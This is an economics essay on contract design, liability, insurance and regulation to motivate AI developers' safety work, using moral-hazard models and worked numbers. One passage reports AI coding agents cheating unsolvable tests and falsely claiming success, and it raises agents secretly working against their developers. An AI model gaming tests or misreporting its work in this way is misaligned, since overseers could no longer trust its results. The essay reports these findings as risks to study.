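In *Repeated Moral Hazard with Persistence*, Mukoyama and Şahin (2004) study the simplest version of this problem. To apply it to AI, suppose a developer trains and releases a model in year one and an improved version in year two. Each year it chooses high effort, which lowers its utility by $c$, or low effort, which does not, and the year then goes well or badly. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a good first year after effort $i$, and $p_{ij}$ the chance of a good second year after effort $i$ in year one and $j$ in year two. For example, $p_{LH}$ is the chance of a good second year after low effort in year one and high effort in year two.

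Suppose, using invented values, that $p_{HH}=0.9$, $p_{HL}=0.5$, $p_{LH}=0.6$, $p_{LL}=0.4$ and the discount factor is $\beta=0.95$. The principal offers a bonus worth $2.5c$ for a good second year. It also rewards a good first year enough that skimping in year one lowers the developer's expected reward by $0.3c$.

| Developer's plan | Effort saved | Expected reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Skimp only in year two | 0.95c | 0.95c |
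| Skimp only in year one | 1.00c | 1.01c |
| Skimp in both years | 1.95c | 1.49c |

The developer gains nothing by skimping in only one year, but it gains almost half of $c$ by skimping in both. After it skimps in year one, effort in year two raises its chance of a good second year by only 0.2 instead of 0.4, so the bonus is no longer large enough to make that effort worthwhile.

The principal therefore has to check whole plans. The developer sees how year one went before it chooses its effort for year two, so it has eight possible plans, seven of which are deviations. The number of plans rises to 128 with three years, 32,768 with four, and more than two billion with five.

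Economists usually avoid this explosion by summarising the past in a single number, the future utility that the principal has promised the agent. The principal can then design the contract one period at a time. But this works only if the principal knows what the rest of the contract is worth to the agent. *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Fernandes and Phelan, 2000) deals with cases in which the principal does not know this. For example, a developer that secretly skimped on safety work last year has worse odds of a good outcome this year than one that did the work, so the same remaining contract is worth a different amount to it.

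Fernandes and Phelan solve this by tracking a second number, the value of the remaining contract to an agent that shirked. The contract must give the promised utility to an agent that worked and no more than this second amount to one that shirked, a condition they call threat keeping. Phelan (1991) had already proposed one such number for every possible past deviation in *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks*. If the last five years of effort all matter and effort has two levels, that makes 32 numbers. Fernandes and Phelan keep the computation feasible by assuming two effort levels, two outcomes and effects that last two periods. Jarque (2008) notes in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence* that increasing any of the three quickly makes the computation unmanageable.

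### When a bad first year should not affect pay

Mukoyama and Şahin solve a two-year version of the problem exactly. They assume that the agent, here the developer, dislikes risk and cannot save, that both sides commit for both years, and that the principal wants high effort in both. Under some conditions, the cheapest contract pays the developer the same whether the first year went well or badly.

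To see why, suppose the principal pays a bonus worth $B$ in utility for a good second year and ignores the first. As in the one-period problem, the cheapest bonus that keeps the developer working in year two is the cost of effort divided by the difference that effort makes:

$$B=\frac{c}{p_{HH}-p_{HL}}.$$

Now consider a developer that skimps in year one and works in year two. It saves $c$ and loses $\beta(p_{HH}-p_{LH})B$ in expected bonus. With the cheapest $B$, this plan does not pay if

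$$\beta(p_{HH}-p_{LH})\ \ge\ p_{HH}-p_{HL}.$$

A developer that skimps in both years saves $(1+\beta)c$ and loses $\beta(p_{HH}-p_{LL})B$, which does not pay if

$$\beta(p_{HL}-p_{LL})\ \ge\ p_{HH}-p_{HL}.$$

Mukoyama and Şahin prove that pay under the optimal contract does not depend on the first outcome exactly when both inequalities hold. In that case, the bonus that keeps the developer working in year two also makes the work in year one worthwhile. Tying pay to the first year's outcome as well would only expose the developer to more risk, for which the principal would have to compensate it.

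The numbers above fail both tests. If $p_{HL}$ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, both hold:

| | $p_{HL}=0.8$ | $p_{HL}=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand side of both conditions | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Left-hand side, skimping only in year one | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Left-hand side, skimping in both years | 0.38 | 0.095 |
| Cheapest bonus $B$ | 10c | 2.5c |
| Should the first year affect pay? | No | Yes |

The case with $p_{HL}=0.8$ describes an AI developer whose early training work matters more than its later fixes. Leaving out the fixes lowers the chance of a good second year from 0.9 to 0.8, while skimping on training lowers it to 0.6. Because the fixes make so little difference, the principal has to offer a large bonus to get them done. With a bonus that large, a developer that skimped on training would save $c$ but lose $2.85c$.

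A regulator might find this contract hard to defend in public, since a serious failure in the first year would not reduce the developer's pay. The contract also makes sense only if the fixes are worth such a large bonus. A principal that forgoes the fixes is again paying for effort made once, and in that case the first year's record should affect pay.

The conditions are also quite demanding. They require $p_{HL}\ge p_{LH}$, which means that skimping on safety in the first year reduces the chance of a good second year at least as much as skimping in the second. If safety effort builds a stock of knowledge that depreciates each year, and the chance of a good year rises in proportion to that stock, the requirement fails because last year's work always counts for less than this year's.

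Mukoyama and Şahin get a different result when training takes time away from current production. Their agent is a worker, but engineers who improve a developer's training methods also have less time to fix its current model. With the numbers in that example, the first outcome no longer occurs when skills lose less than about 41 percent of their value between periods.

In a three-period example with strong persistence, pay stays the same for two periods and then depends entirely on the third period's outcome. But if effort affects only the current period and the next, the third outcome does not reflect the first period's work, and in the example of this case, the first outcome always affects pay. The same would apply to a developer that changes its methods so often that little of its safety work lasts beyond the next model.

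Mukoyama and Şahin cite evidence that pay depends less on the firm's performance for new chief executives than for those close to retirement. Kevin Murphy and Robert Gibbons, who found this pattern, instead explained it by arguing that new chief executives already work hard because good results improve their later careers. The pattern therefore fits the model but is weak evidence for it.

### When old and new work add up

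Jarque finds a case in which joint deviations cause no trouble at all. Each period's outcome depends on a sum of all past effort, in which older effort counts for less:

$$s_t=e_t+\rho e_{t-1}+\rho^2e_{t-2}+\dots$$

Here $e_t$ is effort in period $t$, and $\rho$, between zero and one, is the share of effort's effect that carries over from one period to the next. For a developer, $s_t$ would be the level of safety that its past and present work supports. The cost of effort is proportional to $e_t$.

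Raising $s_t$ by one unit takes one unit of effort now, but $\rho$ units carry over to next year, which saves effort worth $\beta\rho$ today. The net effort is therefore $1-\beta\rho$ per unit. Jarque shows that the principal can treat $s_t$ as ordinary effort with no lasting effect, count each unit as only $1-\beta\rho$ units of effort, and use the standard one-number method. If $\beta$ is 0.95 and $\rho$ is 0.8, each unit of safety takes a net 0.24 units of effort. To hold safety at a level of 10, the developer must put in 10 units of effort in the first year and 2 in each later year.

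Past skimping does no lasting damage here because the cost of safety work is proportional to the amount done. A developer that skimped last year has to do more work to reach any given level of safety, but each additional unit costs it the same as it costs a developer that didn't skimp. Both therefore choose the same level of safety this year, and the principal doesn't need to know whether a developer skimped.

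Payments follow the same pattern as in a model without persistence, so they depend on every period's outcome. Someone who saw only the payments could not tell whether effort had lasting effects. Effort comes earlier, though, because the developer builds up the whole stock at once.

Jarque's result also requires that both sides commit to the contract, that the developer has no hidden savings, and that the desired level of safety never drops faster than old work fades. But the least realistic assumption for AI is probably that cost is proportional to the amount of work. A developer cannot do two years of safety work in a month at the usual cost per unit, because it has a limited number of experienced researchers and some experiments take time. If the cost rises faster than the amount of work, a developer that has fallen behind may prefer to stay behind. Jarque expects that joint deviations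 could then make the optimal contract quite different.

### Early rewards for new approaches

In the models so far, the developer hides how much it works, but in research it can also hide what it works on. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies an investor and an entrepreneur who both want to solve a problem as soon as possible. The entrepreneur can keep working on old approaches or add new ones, any of which may prove useless. The entrepreneur alone bears the cost of each new approach, and so tries too few. The investor sees only whether the problem has been solved, and pays the entrepreneur a share $\alpha(t)$ of the solution's value if it is solved at time $t$.

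The share gives the entrepreneur a reason to broaden the search in two ways, through its size and through how fast it shrinks:

$$\alpha(t)-\frac{\alpha'(t)}{r}=I(t).$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate and $I(t)$ is the constant share that would produce the same breadth of search at time $t$. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a share of 50 percent falling by one percentage point a year gives as much incentive as a constant share of 60 percent.

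Wu finds that the share should fall over time if everyone knows how hard the problem is. A new approach tried early raises the chance of success in every later period, so the investor gains most when the entrepreneur tries many approaches early. Persistence therefore favours early rewards in Wu's model, whereas it favours late ones in Mukoyama and Şahin's. Wu's entrepreneur needs no extra reason to work and receives a single payment on success, which can come at any time. In Mukoyama and Şahin's model, the principal has to keep motivating effort until the end, and a late outcome is also evidence of early effort.

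When the difficulty is unknown, repeated failure makes the entrepreneur pessimistic, and the investor may have to raise the share to keep the search going. Wu isolates this effect in a variant with one approach known to be valid, where the hidden choice is again how hard to work. In this variant, the share never falls while work continues. When both effects are present, the share can fall, rise and fall again. These results exclude contracts with deadlines, and the early rewards depend on the investor's ability to commit. If the investor cannot commit and the difficulty is known, Wu finds an equilibrium with a constant share.

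Much training-time safety work consists of known tasks, such as filtering data and running tests. The developer's hidden choice is how much of this work to do, and Wu's model adds little here. The search for new ways to align more capable models is closer to the problem Wu studies, because a developer can keep refining a favourite technique and neglect others that might work better. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) include choosing between research directions and judging whether research is broad enough among the tasks that people supervise badly.

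But Wu's investor pays for a success that both sides can see. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because that would give it a chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. A large reward for early success on a proxy would encourage developers to find whatever passes the test soonest. Early rewards suit results that others can check at once, such as a method for finding flaws that another team has deliberately planted in a model, but they would be premature for most alignment research.

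### Should developers wait until AI can do the work?

Some people in AI safety expect AI systems to do most safety research later, and conclude that work done now matters little. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes and questions the view that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time". *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) points out that human researchers are slow and scarce, and the job may be too large for them to finish in time. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that it may be worth delaying projects that need a lot of research and development until AI agents can do them. It quotes an optimistic guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that one year with AI that speeds up work threefold and another with a tenfold speed-up would add about six effective years, assuming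 half the benefit is lost to delays and other difficulties.

In Mukoyama and Şahin's notation, the proposal is to choose low effort now and high effort later. If $V$ is the value of a good year to the principal, measured in the same units as $c$, this is the better plan when

$$(p_H-p_L)V+\beta(p_{HH}-p_{LH})V<c.$$

The case for waiting requires that today's models can do little harm whatever the developer does, and that later work can make up for what the developer left undone. If both are true, the left-hand side is small.

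*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar choice. It assumes that AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The developer can stop capability research once, for 12 months, and use the compute for safety research instead. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between rows are more meaningful than the absolute risk levels.

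| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying a pause lowers the risk noticeably only if AI makes safety research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then by only three percentage points. Knowledge gained early protects every later model. A late pause leaves the earlier models less protected, and the developer spends the pause with a more dangerous model already in use.

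A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines how to divide compute between safety research and customers over the same 18 months. The best schedule tested starts with over a third of compute in safety and cuts this to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to the final level of capability. It leaves a 51 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 58 percent for a constant safety share that imposes the same loss on customers. A later peak in safety compute relative to customer use could be optimal only if the productivity of safety research rose more than 3.16-fold, and even that might not be enough.

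Greenblatt's tenfold speed-up would meet this threshold. Gan's results therefore do not refute the case for waiting, but they show that it depends on a large speed-up in research that people can rely on.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the speed-up would be of this kind. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. Before the earliest agents can help, somebody has to establish that they are not secretly working against their developers. Even if no agent ever does so, the agents' research could contain errors that nobody notices. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents with the same weights may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could all be wrong for the same reason.

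Some of the mistakes would look strange to a human researcher. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model knows it is being tested. They also cite results from coding tasks that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors today, but this will become harder as agents take on work that is more difficult to check.

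If they are right, early work raises the value of late work. A developer with good ways of checking AI research could use a great deal of it, while one that had skimped on them would get many results it could not trust. Then $p_{LH}$ is low however capable the later AI systems are, and a developer that skimped early, counting on catching up later, fails to do so. This resembles the example with $p_{HL}=0.5$, in which late effort achieved twice as much after early effort as after skimping, and the first year's record had to affect pay.

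Waiting is reasonable for some tasks. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* accepts that developers can do some safety work only when they are close to building human-level AI, but argues that this is no reason to get there faster. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that developers can already automate much of the work in processes that people have designed, and can at least prepare to automate research itself. Developers can prepare early and still leave the largest research projects until later, which seems better than postponing everything.

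A principal cannot tell a developer that is sensibly waiting from one that is shirking, because both do little now and promise to do more later. The postponed work will still require compute and staff, and rivals may be just as close behind. Carlsmith lists too little time and too little investment among the most serious ways in which automated alignment research could fail. A developer that postpones safety work because competition is fierce has given no reason to expect that it will spare the resources more easily when its models are more valuable.

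## Can a developer be made answerable for disasters it could never pay for?

Suppose that skipping some of its safety work saves a developer 100 million dollars a year and raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Skipping the work pays unless a disaster costs the developer at least

$$\frac{100\ \text{million}}{0.003-0.001}=50\ \text{billion dollars}.$$

This assumes the developer always has to answer for a disaster. If victims could prove the developer responsible only half the time, the figure would be 100 billion.

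Some developers have this much to lose. In mid-2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, although it had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before, Anthropic at about $60 billion, and the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion. Anthropic has grown a great deal since then. In the first half of 2026, it spent over four times its early-2025 yearly revenue on computing and infrastructure alone.

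However, victims could recover much less than a startup's valuation, because much of what it owns is algorithms and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and its staff can leave. A sudden liability of 20 billion dollars would probably have bankrupted the smaller startups in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to raise more money from investors. But a developer's incentives depend on what its owners lose, and in a bankruptcy they lose the startup's full value even if the victims recover little of it.

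### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it causes. Such a firm takes too little care because it ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. If the firm can lose at most $A$, it will spend no more than $(q_L-q_H)A$ a year to lower the yearly chance of a disaster from $q_L$ to $q_H$. If the disaster does damage $D$, the same reduction is worth $(q_L-q_H)D$ to society.

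| Most the developer can lose | Most it will spend a year to lower the chance from 0.3 to 0.1 percent |
|---|---|
| 5 billion | 10 million |
| 50 billion | 100 million |
| 300 billion | 600 million |

Suppose a safety measure reduces the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Society gains if the measure costs less than $2 billion a year. A developer worth $300 billion can't lose more than that, so it would pay $100 million a year for the measure but not $1 billion. Even very rich developers are therefore judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough.

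Having few assets can also lower the cost of care to a developer, because if a disaster bankrupts it, the money it spent on safety would have gone to victims anyway. This saving is small for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the developer saves on average 0.1 percent of the cost of its safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews evidence from environmental damage, which strongly suggests that firms with little to lose take less care.

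The liability rule makes some difference. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence for AI developers, partly because strict liability works badly near insolvency. Under strict liability, a developer with less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether its model does one trillion dollars of damage or five, so it has no reason to choose the safer of two ways to release the model. Negligence gives it a reason, because the safer choice may persuade a jury that it was careful.

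Another of Ramakrishnan's examples can be used to check how far this advantage goes. A developer with 5 billion dollars can choose among safety regimes that reduce the chance of a 200-billion-dollar disaster. The last three columns show the cost of the regime plus the developer's expected liability, in millions of dollars, assuming courts judge care perfectly.

| Safety regime | Cost (millions) | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, court requires "advanced" | Negligence, court requires "comprehensive" |
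|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced regime if courts require it. The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, since it prevents $1.8 billion more in expected damage than the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer goes back to the basic one and risks being held liable. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive regime as well, but with these numbers the incentive is too weak. Courts would therefore get more care by requiring the advanced regime than by requiring the comprehensive one.

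### Taking away future profits

A firm with few assets may still expect large profits, and a principal that controls those profits can threaten to take them away. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best contract of this kind. Its motivating examples are industrial accidents, such as the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas, and bank losses in the financial crisis.

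Their agent runs a business of size $X$, which earns a steady profit but occasionally causes a large loss. The principal, which could be a financier, an insurer or society at large, bears the loss. Losses arrive at random, at a rate of $\lambda$ a year if the agent works to prevent them and $\lambda+\Delta\lambda$ if it shirks. Shirking is worth $BX$ a year to the agent. The principal sees the losses but not the effort. Both are risk-neutral, and the agent is more impatient than the principal.

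The contract keeps track of the agent's continuation value $W$, which is the present value of everything the agent can still expect to gain from the relationship. Suppose that each loss lowers $W$ by $H$. If the agent shirks for a short time $dt$, it gains $BX\,dt$ and raises the chance of losing $H$ by $\Delta\lambda\,dt$. It therefore prefers to work if

$$H\ \ge\ \frac{B}{\Delta\lambda}X = bX.$$

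For a developer of size 1 with the numbers at the start of this section, $b$ is again 50 billion dollars. The developer no longer has to own that amount, but it must expect to earn it. Since $W$ cannot fall below zero, the developer must always have at least $bX$ at stake. Between losses, its stake changes according to

$$dW=(\rho W+\lambda bX)\,dt-\text{payments},$$

where $\rho$ is its discount rate. The term $\rho W$ is interest on the gains it is waiting for. The term $\lambda bX$ compensates it for the losses that even a careful developer will sometimes have.

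The principal sets the drop after a loss at exactly $bX$. A larger drop would not produce more effort, and it would bring the developer closer to the point where the principal has to shrink a profitable business.

While its record is poor, the developer receives no pay. After enough time without a loss, the principal lets the business grow, and after more time it starts to pay the developer. Growth comes before pay because it increases the profits that the two will eventually share, which makes waiting less costly. It also makes shirking more tempting, so the principal usually allows it only once the developer has enough at stake. A loss stops the pay immediately, and further losses stop growth too. (If growth is cheap enough, it never stops.)

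After several losses, the developer may have so little left at stake that the threat of losing it no longer deters shirking. The principal then has to reduce the temptation by making the business smaller. After a loss, the developer has $W-bX$ left, and it must have at least $b$ at stake for each unit of size, so the new size can be at most $(W-bX)/b$.

Suppose incidents are fairly frequent, at 0.1 a year after careful work and 0.3 a year after careless work. If shirking still saves 100 million dollars a year, $b$ is 500 million dollars.

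| Stake before the incident | Stake after it | Size the developer may keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 0.7 billion | 100% |
| 1.0 billion | 0.5 billion | 100% |
| 0.8 billion | 0.3 billion | 60% |
| 0.6 billion | 0.1 billion | 20% |

Recovery is slow. With a discount rate of 6 percent and no growth, a developer at the minimum stake needs 5.3 years without an incident before it can have another without shrinking. Even a careful developer has a 41 percent chance of an incident in that time. If growth is slow, a business can shrink to nothing in the long run even though the agent worked all along. The principal knows the agent worked, because the contract makes working worthwhile, but it has to punish the agent for bad luck anyway. Biais and colleagues assume that the principal will carry out the punishment, but a real regulator might not.

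Rare disasters call for a harsher contract. It is expensive for the principal to keep an impatient developer waiting for a large reward, and a disaster that hardly ever happens gives it little reason to do so. Biais and colleagues show that the gradual contract is best only if the yearly profit, after expected losses, exceeds

$$(\rho-r)\,b\left(2+\frac{r}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $r$ is the principal's discount rate. If $r$ is 5 percent, this comes to 12.5 million dollars a year for the frequent incidents and 26 billion for the disasters that open this section. A developer that earns less should have only the minimum at stake. The first disaster then uses up its whole stake, and the principal closes the business.

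A regulator could make this threat without paying anything, because the profits come from customers. A developer that needs a licence and would lose it after a disaster has 50 billion dollars at stake once it expects to earn about 3 billion a year for as long as it keeps the licence. A company's valuation is a rough estimate of its continuation value, so losing a licence could hurt OpenAI's owners far more than a court judgment their company could pay.

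### What downsizing would mean for an AI developer

In the model, a smaller business earns less, causes less damage and gains less from shirking, all in the same proportion. A regulator could limit an AI developer's size by capping the compute it may use for training, the number of customers it may serve, or the tasks its models may carry out without human approval. Each of these limits would affect the developer's incentives quite differently.

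Making a model safe costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a cap on customers reduces the profits the developer could lose but hardly reduces what it would save by skimping on safety. When Biais and colleagues relax the assumption that the gain from shirking is proportional to size, the stake left after a loss must be at least $B(X')/\Delta\lambda$, where $B(X')$ is the gain from shirking at the new size. If that gain barely falls, no cap on customers will restore the developer's incentives.

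A cap on training compute fits the principal-agent model better, because a developer that trains fewer or smaller AI models has less safety work to skip. But it does nothing about the AI models people already use, so a regulator would probably want to limit deployment as well, simply to reduce the damage.

Biais and colleagues also recommend regulating managers' pay so that it depends on long track records and falls after large losses. This seems sensible for AI developers, whose managers can rush a model's training and leave before anything goes wrong.

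The contract works only if the developer has future profits that the principal can withhold after a disaster. If the disaster destroys the company, or the economy in which it would have earned those profits, nothing is left to withhold. The developer still has some reason to take care, because it would lose its entire continuation value, but the principal cannot make the penalty any larger. A developer with a continuation value of 10 billion dollars would spend at most 20 million dollars a year to lower the annual chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, even if the disaster would kill millions of people. Penalties for smaller incidents can add to this incentive if the same careless work also makes those incidents more likely.

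The model also assumes that today's effort affects only today's chance of a loss, so an agent that has shirked becomes safe again as soon as it resumes work. But an AI model trained carelessly may keep its flaws for as long as people use it, whatever its developer does later.

This makes careless training easier to deter beforehand. If skimping once saves 100 million dollars and raises the yearly chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points for three years, the developer needs to lose only about 17 billion in a disaster, instead of 50 billion. The contract works less well after training, though. A developer that knows its model is flawed already expects to lose its future profits, so the threat of losing them deters it less than the principal believes. If a few years pass without a disaster, the contract could even allow the developer to grow.

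Lasting flaws also change what the principal should do after a disaster. In the model, a loss gives no information about the chance of another, so a developer with a large enough stake may continue at full size. If the cause could be a flaw from training, the same AI system may well cause another disaster, and the principal should withdraw it regardless of the developer's remaining stake.

### Insurers as a second principal

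An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster also wants the developer to do its safety work, and can set conditions before a disaster happens. This makes the insurer a second principal, alongside the regulator.

In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008) show how an insurance policy can carry out their contract even if the insurer cannot see effort. The firm keeps cash reserves equal to its continuation value and pays the first $bX$ of every loss from them, and the insurer pays the rest. The premium falls as reserves build up and rises after an accident. If reserves run low, the firm must shrink.

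The firm would pay the first 500 million dollars of losses from the frequent incidents and the first 50 billion from the rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most cover any company can buy commercially at about 20 billion. For the rare disasters, an insurer that cannot see safety work would therefore need the developer to bear more than the insurer itself could cover. If the insurer covered the whole loss, the developer would have no financial reason to take care. Shavell made this point about compulsory liability insurance, which he thought desirable only if insurers could observe care and adjust premiums to it.

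Nuclear power offers a precedent for insurers that do observe how much care their policyholders take. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect power plants, and it sets premiums partly by what they find. The industry also has a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, whose members must join a body that inspects plants and shares good practice. That body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator that he had ignored warnings.

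Trout wants to copy much of this system for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable to outsiders for the resulting harm and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their capacity on the developers.

Trout would also cap the liability. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a cap set well above what a developer owns, with mandatory insurance up to that level, would put more money at stake than before. Without any cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Trout doubts that a cap much above 200 billion dollars would make developers more careful, and expects that it would only reduce their activity. Commercial insurance ends far below that amount, so he envisages government reinsurance or indemnities for the remaining risk.

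Trout also expects compulsory insurance to correct for developers' optimism. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for the risk of a future loss.

Trout's proposal conflicts with Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence. Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that under negligence an insurer can reduce its payments by helping clients in court instead of making them safer. If one insurer covers the whole industry, it may even want to keep safety standards low, because courts often judge care by industry custom. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is strongest for uninsured losses. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem up to the cap, but strict liability would still give a developer no reason to make a disaster above the cap less severe.

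### When insurance makes developers safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that comes with being insured. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when this is likely. Trout now works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the paper.

Insurers do most to prevent losses when they have a few large clients, specialise in one industry and face little competition. If an insurer in a competitive market pays for safety research, its rivals may use the results to undercut it. Mutuals are especially good at prevention because their clients own them and gain directly from fewer losses. Insurers also do more to prevent losses when the possible losses are large, because they cannot wait for a few years of claims before studying the risk.

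A broad, shallow mandate would meet few of these conditions. It would require many firms that develop or use AI to insure against many kinds of harm, with coverage limits of around $100 million. Insurers could exclude catastrophes. They would probably compete for customers, charge too little and wait for data. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives, which would have no reason to be stricter than their owners.

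A narrow, deep insurance mandate would apply only to the few leading developers and to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it does not own by itself. Insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurance companies offer the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

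Premiums alone would be a weak incentive. Suppose an insurer can see safety work perfectly and charges exactly the expected loss. For $2 billion of cover, it would charge $6 million a year if the chance of disaster were 0.3 percent and $2 million if it were 0.1 percent. A developer that reduced the chance from 0.3 to 0.1 percent through safety work costing $100 million would save only $4 million on its premium. Even with $20 billion of cover, it would save only $40 million.

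Real premiums would be much higher, because insurers charge for uncertainty. They might ask for more than 10 percent of the limit, which is over 200 million a year for 2 billion of cover. A discount of half would give a careful developer enough reason to do the work, but an insurer so unsure of the risk probably would not know which developers deserved it. Trout concedes that insurers may have to set prices by crude measures, such as the size of a developer's operations. This would discourage developers from doing too much too fast, but it would not reward them for training more carefully.

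An insurer's right to refuse cover could be much more powerful. If a developer may not operate without insurance, it would risk all of its future profits by refusing to do the safety work an insurer demands. Cyber insurers already require customers to use multi-factor authentication. A similar approach would work for training only if insurers knew which safety work to require.

Insurers' record with new risks is mixed. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, as well as other known dangers that they could not measure precisely. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid pandemic caught insurers and governments unprepared, and a new kind of AI disaster could do the same. Insurance also leaves the richest developers' incentives largely unchanged, because they already have far more to lose than any insurer could cover. Trout expects the main benefits to come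 from shared safety research and from insurers' greater attention to unlikely catastrophes.

### When others can also prevent the harm

In the cases so far, only the developer could prevent a disaster. But if criminals use an AI model to attack a bank, the bank can prevent some of the harm by repairing its software. Gans studies a case like this, where a bank and an attacker both search for unknown weaknesses in the bank's systems. The bank repairs the weaknesses it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. Staged access lets the bank use the AI model for a while before the attacker gets it.

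The bank's liability for harm determines how hard it searches during this time. Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its weaknesses soon will hurry to find one first, so the bank's extra spending on defence may exceed the harm it prevents.

As the head start gets longer, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because the bank can work on its weaknesses while the attacker still has no access to the model. In Gans's main case, where the bank has few weaknesses initially, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But a long head start also keeps everyone else from using the model, so a shorter one with partial liability may be better overall.

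The agent in this model is the bank, not the AI developer, so Gans's result doesn't support leniency toward developers that skimp on training. It does suggest that a regulator should make a single decision about both when a dangerous capability becomes widely available and how much its potential victims must pay if they fail to defend themselves.

### Rules that apply before any harm

Ramakrishnan thinks that even a well-designed liability system would be inadequate for the most dangerous AI models. A developer can cite its internal tests of a model's risks as proof of care, but victims may use the same tests to show that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. The threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage the research that outsiders most need from developers.

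It can also make a developer in trouble more reckless. After a disaster, years may pass before a court decides who must pay. A developer that expects to lose the case and go bankrupt has little more to lose, so it may race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Companies in financial distress often take such risks, which economists call gambling for resurrection. In the terms of Biais and colleagues, the developer's continuation value is below the minimum. Their contract would reduce the developer's size at this point, but a court normally doesn't act until it has reached a judgment.

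Legislators could change some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms and disclose them, or that do not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if their company had not hired such investigators. The risk to their own money could influence them even when the company is insolvent, though no manager could pay for a catastrophe either.

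He concludes that governments also need rules that apply before any harm occurs. Developers should have to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and independent experts or officials should have the power to check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He changed his mind because they are now emerging.

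Guerreiro and colleagues find that neither official approval nor mandatory testing is enough by itself. But if tests are cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers have limited liability. Tests for the worst dangers of AI may be expensive and inconclusive, since some capabilities are discovered only after release.

A regulator that can halt a training run or a release acts before there is any damage to pay for, so its power does not depend on the developer's wealth. The regulator still needs some way to tell whether the developer has done the safety work.

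## What can outsiders observe of safety work, and when should they inspect?

When disasters are rare, a possible loss of $50 billion can be needed to stop a developer from skipping safety work that costs $100 million a year. If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing the missing work, a penalty of $200 million is enough, and most leading developers could pay that. The penalty can be smaller because an inspection is far more likely than a disaster to expose the neglect. This assumes that inspectors can observe some evidence of whether the work was done.

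### When is a signal worth using?

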